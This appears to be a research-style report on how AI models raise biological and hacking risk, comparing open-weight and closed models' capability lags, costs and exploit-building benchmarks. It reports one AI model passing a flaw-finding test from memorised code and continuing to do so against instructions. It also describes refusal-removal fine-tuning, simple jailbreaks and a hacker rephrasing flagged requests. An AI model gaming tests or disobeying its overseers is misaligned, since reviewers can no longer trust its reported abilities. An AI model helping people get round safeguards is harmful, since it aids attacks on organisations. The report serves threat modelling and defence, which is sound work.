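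AI helped novices much more with work done on a computer. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Active Site used largely the same models, so the difference probably came from the tasks. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws a similar conclusion from the two results.

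The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were evidently not getting the most out of them. That is a reason to expect the results to go out of date. In 2023 a novice in biology was usually a novice with language models too. Active Site gave everyone four hours of AI training before the trial, and many students will soon have used these tools for years. Hong and colleagues also expect better interfaces and tools that automate laboratory work to change how much help a beginner gets. A threat model should therefore specify its novice's skill with AI as well as with biology.

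In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That gives threat modelers a specific result to look for, which a higher score on a virology exam does not.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

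Most of these studies tested models that their developers still controlled. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI had to consider people who would retrain the model to make it more dangerous. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of retraining themselves in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The paper describes an attacker who has expertise in machine learning, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far from a novice, though novices could use the altered model if the attacker published it.

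The study had four stages:

1. The researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until its refusal rate was close to zero. Its general abilities hardly suffered.
2. They trained one version on biology questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and taught it to make better use of a web browser.
3. They trained another version on 264 hacking puzzles, with a browser and a command line, and kept professional-level puzzles back for the final test.
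4. They compared the results with a version of o3 that rarely refused and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered model beat the estimated expert score of 20 percent. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It also did worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, including the Virology Capabilities Test, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

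The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on professional puzzles was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. No model solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other methods, such as having the model choose among several next steps, added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching source code in private, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

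Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Developers reduce these weaknesses as they make models better at long tasks, even if nobody trains the models to attack anything, so this part of the result was likely to go out of date quickly.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered before releasing the models. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach that level in biology or hacking. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight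 model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. OpenAI therefore published the weights, though Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model for harm, so its comparison with other open-weight models probably underestimated what attackers could do with those models, which made gpt-oss look like a bigger addition than it was. That error was on the side of caution, but the study was less cautious in using limited training data and simple harnesses. It also relied on test scores to judge how much a novice would benefit, in the same summer that Active Site's trial was finding such scores a poor guide.

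### Newer open-weight models

Fifteen months later, Reflection AI ran the same four kinds of SecureBio test on 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. It used only the questions without images and did not fine-tune the other companies' models for harm.

| Test | Expert reference score | Best open-weight score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
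| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The altered gpt-oss had generally been the strongest open-weight model in OpenAI's biology tests. The released version led none of Reflection AI's four tests, and four other models beat it on virology. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's best scores came from a model with special training and a browser. Still, Reflection AI's results strengthen one argument for the 2025 decision, that gpt-oss adds little to what attackers can already download. The finding that its worst case fell short of "High" applies only to gpt-oss, and a defender can't extend it to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 without repeating the experiment on them.

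Like OpenAI, Reflection AI used a moving baseline in its release decision. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because the model added nothing material beyond what comparable open-weight models already offered.

The attacker in the 2025 study also had to fine-tune the model, which is now often unnecessary. Reflection AI tested how often the models refused high-risk biology requests. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 percent, Beam 64.6 percent and gpt-oss-120b 61.3 percent, while none of the other ten refused more than 35.9 percent. Someone who downloads one of those ten will usually get an answer without fine-tuning, although Active Site's results suggest that a beginner may still struggle to use that answer in a laboratory.

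## 2025 and 2026: measuring how far attackers' models trail the frontier

An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards can download an open-weight model instead, so a threat model needs an estimate of how capable the best open-weight models are. Researchers usually express this as the open-weight lag, the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed one. If defenders are told when a closed model gains a dangerous capability, they have roughly that long to prepare.

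### Matching an open-weight model to an older closed one

The most direct method is to test an open-weight model, find the older closed model that did about as well on the same tasks, and subtract one release date from the other. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such measurement for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

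AISI began with 70 short, self-contained tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code or breaking into a website. Eighteen were suited to technical people who knew little about security, 25 to apprentices, 19 to practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 to experts. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was 131 days, or just over four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

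AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Compromising it fully requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The difference matters to an attacker, because a skilled person can help a model past one hard step but gains much less from a model that needs constant supervision.

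AISI based its headline lag of 4 to 7 months on these results. Its unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The newer range describes only GLM-5.2, since DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading closed model at hacking. Reporting the lag for the best open-weight model is reasonable, because attackers can choose which model to download.

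AISI acknowledges that the evidence from the networks is thinner, because it has only a few of them. The networks also contain no defenders trying to stop the attack. There are more short tasks, but only eight are at expert level, the level defenders most want to know about.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek's model for the price of one Opus run, though this would achieve little if the model stalled at the same step every time. AISI also compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved on every attempt. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI did not run the open-weight models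 through their developers' own services, so its real costs may have been different.

AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match later advances. The four-month figure describes how quickly an open-weight model reached the frontier's February level. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A defender who expected open-weight models to match them by August, four months later, would be assuming that a large jump takes no longer to match than an ordinary improvement.

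### Putting many models on one scale

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government agency, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of results. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

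*pᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the scores, then reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or 91 percent.

On this scale, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, which agrees with AISI's estimate of a four-month lag. The same agency found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, so the model's lag was longer overall than in hacking.

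A single ability score works well only if all models find the same tasks hard. CAISI's separate results, in percent, show how much a comparison can depend on the test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
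| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The science questions show no lag, but all four models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a better model to score higher. A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. On the last test, ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which AISI had tested two months before GLM-5.2 came out.

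CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters for these capability tests, so their scores in the table reflect more capability than most criminals can get from them. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks that could pass for ordinary security work. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 instead of using a filtered closed model may therefore give up less capability than the scores suggest.

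The figures also went out of date quickly. A month after GLM-5.2's release, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench in a joint assessment by the two governments' institutes, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. It remained well behind the best closed models.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has a separate version for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as high on the hacking index as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that result to 16 October 2026.

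On the general index, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months. By May 2026 the average for the year so far was four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A four-month lag can correspond to eight months' worth of progress if the closed models have improved unusually fast since they passed the open-weight model's score.

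### How long a task the model can finish

Another method is to measure time horizons: researchers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50 percent. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied this method to hacking in 2026. It tested models from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6 on seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals, according to *Import AI 452*.

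Lyptus found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026, trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months. That lag equals the doubling time since 2024, so GLM-5 could presumably handle tasks about half as long as they could.

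The token budget mattered more than the lag. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens for the tasks it had failed. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Some of the gain probably came from retrying, because Lyptus reran only the failed tasks. It's unclear whether GLM-5 would benefit as much, but if it did, an attacker willing to spend several times more per task could make up the whole lag.

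Horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, put the horizon of the best models in June 2025 at six minutes, using five benchmarks and one attempt per task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at more than an hour by mid-2025. Threat modelers shouldn't compare horizons from different studies.

The rate of growth looks more consistent, but it has changed too. Peters found a doubling time of about five months. In November 2025, AISI estimated at most eight months. It had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's results for software tasks implied a similar 4.2 months. The new estimate starts in late 2024, when models that reason at length appeared, while the trend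 in AISI's earlier report goes back to 2023. Part of the revision therefore probably comes from leaving out slower years.

A small change in doubling time soon makes a large difference to a forecast. If the length of tasks models can handle doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8 times in one year and 8 times in two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the figures are 5.9 and 34. An author who had used the November estimate for a two-year forecast would have needed to raise it about fourfold three months later.

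If an open-weight model is *L* months behind the best closed model and horizons double every *D* months, the closed model can handle tasks about 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four months gives a factor of 1.8, and a lag of seven months gives 2.8. If progress speeds up while the lag stays the same, attackers fall further behind in ability.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and AISI could not say whether they had started a new one. AISI's tests were also nearing the limit of what they could measure. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable across years. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

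### Why the measured lags differ

The most recent general comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), on 3 December put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Including the earlier results, estimates of the lag range from about 3 to 10 months.

| Measurement | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | released January to September | hacking | 6–10 months |
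| Epoch AI, October 2025 | average | general | 3 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | GLM-5 | hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | average since January | general | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on a network |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking and general | 4 and 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 months |
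| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo | general | 3 and 6 months |

Much of the variation in lag estimates comes from the tasks tested. GLM-5.2 did best on short, well-defined problems both in AISI's tests and in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which also included multi-stage attacks and open-ended research on real software. An attacker who needs help with one part of an attack therefore faces a shorter lag than one who wants the model to carry out the whole attack. Using the same tests every year doesn't solve the problem, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for earlier models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks.

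Developers also train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind, and test questions can end up in the training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on CAISI's unpublished software test, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. If open-weight developers train for well-known benchmarks more than closed developers do, public tests understate the lag.

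Weak testing makes open-weight models look less capable than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* cites another test, in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security challenges and Claude Opus, using the testing company's own harness, solved 35. Both the model and the harness differed, so the two scores don't show how much of the gap an attacker could close with better software.

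The lag also depends on which closed models count. Developers test their best models privately before releasing them, and release some only to selected users. The lag is longer if researchers measure it from when a developer first has a capability than if they measure it from public release. The longer figure may better reflect how far ahead the developer is, but it's a poor measure of the preparation window, because a hospital gets no extra time to prepare from a model it doesn't know about and can't use.

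The measured lag also depends on the date it is counted from, because it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then drops. AISI counted back from GLM-5.2's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, compare the best open-weight model with the top closed models of "6-7 months ago", which seems to mean counting back from October. GLM-5.3 was already available in August, so it may have been only four or five months behind on its release day.

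A release can also give attackers several abilities at once, some of which they have waited for longer than others. The LessWrong analysis *how far behind are open models* counts a gap of around ten months for Kimi K2.5, although the model was less than ten months behind the frontier. Closed models had reached some of the abilities it matched much earlier than others, and attackers without access to a closed model had waited around ten months for the earliest ones. Measuring only how far a new model's top score trails the frontier gives the shortest of these waits.

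None of these figures measures when attacks begin. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates three delays: the lag between releases, the time people take to switch to a new model, and the time until they use it in a real attack or defence. Switching can be quick. When Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its systems, commercial models, though more capable, refused to analyse the attackers' files, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

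### What the same ability costs a year later

A price measurement tracks the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, RAND, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that do about equally well on many benchmarks. GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, cost about one-fifteenth as much. The price fell almost fourfold a year. At that rate, an attack that costs $1,000 to run today would cost about $270 in a year and $75 in two years.

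A single release can cut the price further than two years of gradual change would. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. A threat model that depends on cost should therefore use current prices rather than a trend wherever possible.

Token prices alone can be misleading, since a cheap model that needs 50 attempts may cost more than an expensive one that succeeds on the first. AISI avoided this problem by comparing costs only on tasks that both models always solved, but those tasks tend to be easy. A cheap model's price is irrelevant on tasks it can't do. Falling prices therefore matter most for attacks that already work and that attackers want to repeat thousands of times.

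### Models small enough for a home computer

The best open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. Most attackers would have to rent hardware to run either model, which would expose them to the takedown requests that the NTIA had in mind.

An attacker who wants to run a model entirely at home needs a smaller one and has to wait longer for it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. The largest open-weight models lagged by 3 to 7 months, which suggests that working at home delays an attacker by up to several more months.

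Puri measured the same trend by model size, using public leaderboard scores for more than 5,000 open models, averaged over six tests. For each date, Puri took the models above a certain average score and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. For an average score of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year. A drop from 70 billion parameters to 7 billion, for example, reduces the memory needed from about 140 gigabytes to 14, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

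The best score on the leaderboard was 52 percent, so this result covers moderately good models of the period, not the frontier. Puri also accepts that developers may have tuned some models to score well on the tests. The paper appeared in January 2026, but its references suggest that Puri collected most of the evidence by May 2025, so the trend may already have changed.

Puri then estimated how much computing a criminal would need for fraud and disinformation campaigns. The method had four steps:

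1. Choose a documented campaign of each type, such as an automated disinformation campaign about Brexit with 50,000 to 100,000 posts, or an email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars.
2. Break it into pieces of text, images and audio that a model could generate.
3. Measure the computing each piece takes on an older data-centre chip, the Nvidia V100, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.
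4. Repeat the calculation many times with different model sizes, message lengths and image resolutions to get a range.

A single V100 or the chip in a high-end Apple desktop computer could handle much of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the highest estimates.

This shows that a shortage of computing power wouldn't stop these campaigns, but not that they would work. The simulation assumed that small models were good enough, which Puri admits is not fully proven. Puri cites some support for this in the case of persuasion, from an experiment in which open models with only 7 billion parameters were more persuasive about politics than a human control group. But a campaign also needs accounts that platforms don't close and people who read the posts, and the calculation included neither.

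Puri's conclusion about regulation is better supported. The EU's AI Act treats models as a potential systemic risk if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and US export controls restrict the most powerful chips. Puri's small models fall below both limits. Lowering the limits would not help much, because each of the ordinary research and business tasks that Puri measured, such as predicting protein structures, used more computing than any of the campaigns. Limits low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore block those tasks too.

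### Will the gap close?

MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that it eventually will. Their working paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (summarised in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI*, 2026) compares a developer whose training spending grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 each time it trains a model. It compares their models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

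The argument depends on how loss falls as computing grows. In a simplified form,

loss = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−*a*),

where *C* is effective computing (the number of operations, adjusted for better algorithms), *E* is a floor that no model can get below, and *k* and *a* are constants. Each tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the floor, so the improvements keep getting smaller. Better hardware and algorithms help both developers, and the rich one runs out of room to improve first.

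In the brief, better algorithms double effective computing every eight months, and better hardware doubles computing power about every two years. Together, these mean a fixed budget buys about four times as much effective computing each year. The table applies this growth rate to both developers, using an invented value of 0.15 for *a* and a starting distance to the floor of 1.

| Year | Meek developer's distance to the floor | Rich developer's distance | Gap |
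|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The gap peaks at about 0.24 in the fourth year and then shrinks, even though the rich developer's budget keeps growing. If performance had no ceiling and rose by the same amount with every tenfold increase in computing power, the rich developer would pull further ahead every year. The dispute is therefore partly about which of these two patterns better describes the abilities attackers need.

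A small difference in loss may still produce a large difference in hacking ability. Suppose one model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 99 percent of the time and another 97 percent. If a single mistake ends the attack, the first model succeeds about 72 percent of the time and the second about 38 percent. The MIT group accepts that small differences can have large effects in contests between opponents. It is also unsure whether its model applies when developers train on AI-generated data or find new methods, since AI models could then learn skills that are not in human text. Leading developers already rely heavily on this kind of training, which weakens the forecast considerably.

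The measured lags don't show clearly whether the gap is closing. AISI's figures for hacking fell between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months to four. The differences between methods are as large as either change. A slow convergence over ten years would also be hard to see in two years of data, and knowing about it would be of little use to someone planning for next year.

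The meek-models argument also concerns people who train their own models, whereas attackers mostly use models published by well-funded companies. Z.ai, for example, was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI. If Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and the other leading open-weight developers stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow by a month every month, however cheap it became to train a small model.

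## April to November 2026: a restricted hacking capability reaches open weights

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models that made large jumps in AISI's hacking tests that month. The company gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate," possibly to people who would not use them safely.

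Less than five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. The episode tests a stated prediction about how capabilities spread and shows how much defenders did in the meantime.

### What Mythos Preview could do

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make software do something it should prevent, such as handing over private files. Building one is often much harder than finding the flaw, but most earlier tests of AI models stopped once a model showed that a flaw was real. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview because it could build partial exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

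Two new benchmarks measured this hacking capability. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 flaws that developers had already fixed in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome. The model gets the faulty version and the fix, and software checks which of 16 results it achieves. The highest is running arbitrary code inside the engine. Mythos Preview did this with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard harness, but one did with two flaws using a proprietary harness.

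ExploitGym is larger, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. With two hours per task and some of the usual protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, did so in 15. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, though ExploitBench's developers checked the results. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), an Epoch AI review of the public evidence, also found a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

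Anthropic's April prediction had no date, so it was hard to refute. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues made a much more useful prediction, that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to twelve months, between late November 2026 and late May 2027. They did not specify a test for whether another model had reached that level.

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read this as an admission that governments could no longer keep the capabilities behind such attacks from attackers. Uren argued that governments should focus on securing computer systems, because open-weight models were already very useful to expert hackers, even if they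 could not run whole campaigns by themselves.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time.

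Z.ai attributed the improvement to post-training on an unchanged base model. It had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. OpenAI had tried something similar with gpt-oss a year earlier, but the model barely improved. Z.ai started from a much more capable model, which probably explains a good part of the difference. Anyone watching only for large new training runs would not have seen GLM-5.3 coming. The weights of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had been public since June, so another group with enough skill and computing power could in principle have made a similar improvement without telling anyone.

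Z.ai compared its model with Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model that only vetted organisations could use. Baptista and Chen reported the figures.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

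GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. In the additional four hours, it finished 25 more tasks, compared with 66 more for Mythos 5.

But Anthropic's prediction concerned its April model, so the right comparison is Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5. In July CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent. If Z.ai's figure of 54.4 percent is comparable, an open-weight model had closed nearly all of that gap in one release. Different organisations ran the tests, so a difference of a few points means little.

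The delay drew attention to the release without making it much safer. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use their models that are most capable of exploiting flaws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills approach the best available. By early September anyone could download GLM-5.3 and follow the instructions in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, for running it on their own machines.

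### How close GLM-5.3 came

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In 410 attempts to build an exploit, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times.

That is 12 percent against 14 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both models failed most of the time, but failure has little consequence for an attacker when nobody sees the attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, ten attempts would give GLM-5.3 a 73 percent chance of at least one working exploit and Mythos Preview 77 percent. Real flaws vary a lot in difficulty, so ten attempts at a hard one would be less likely to succeed.

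Anthropic sells closed models and had restricted its own, so it had reasons to describe an unrestricted competitor as dangerous. But other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

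The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular had seen closed models begin to make this kind of progress in December 2025, with GPT-5.2, more than eight months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

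Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Comparing the altered code with a remembered version is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Closed models did this too, so it doesn't necessarily make GLM-5.3 look better than its competitors. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

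Cheng and colleagues correctly predicted that the capability would spread, but they expected it to take longer. GLM-5.3's weights came out just over three months after their forecast, about half their shortest estimate. This holds if the relevant capability is building exploits, which is a reasonable choice because Anthropic had given it as a main reason for restricting Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues accepted that similarly capable models "have now arrived." Measured by exploit building, the restricted model's lead lasted a little under five months, within the four to seven months that AISI had measured for ordinary improvements. The gap seems to have been wider for attacks that run from start to finish, though the evidence for that is thinner.

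GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to reduce the danger. It refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques all failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested, but real criminals have got past the safeguards of older Claude models. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, telling the models that the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker rephrased the request. The hacker seems to have had little skill, and left a CV with a full name on one of the computers used for the attacks.

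### Using a fix before it reaches the public

When developers of open-source software fix a flaw, the corrected code often becomes public before users get the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the correction and exploit it against people who still have the old version. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. They have long known about it and mostly tolerated it, because turning a fix into an exploit took either weeks of work by scarce experts or access to a restricted frontier model. Threat models were usually based on the assumption that few attackers could build an exploit before the update arrived.

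Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* weakened that assumption in June. An "N-day" is a flaw that is already public. Working alone, Mythos Preview built exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Anthropic's generally available models could also build some exploits when the company switched off their safeguards. But outsiders couldn't use Mythos Preview or switch off those safeguards, so a defender could still argue that most attackers couldn't build exploits this way.

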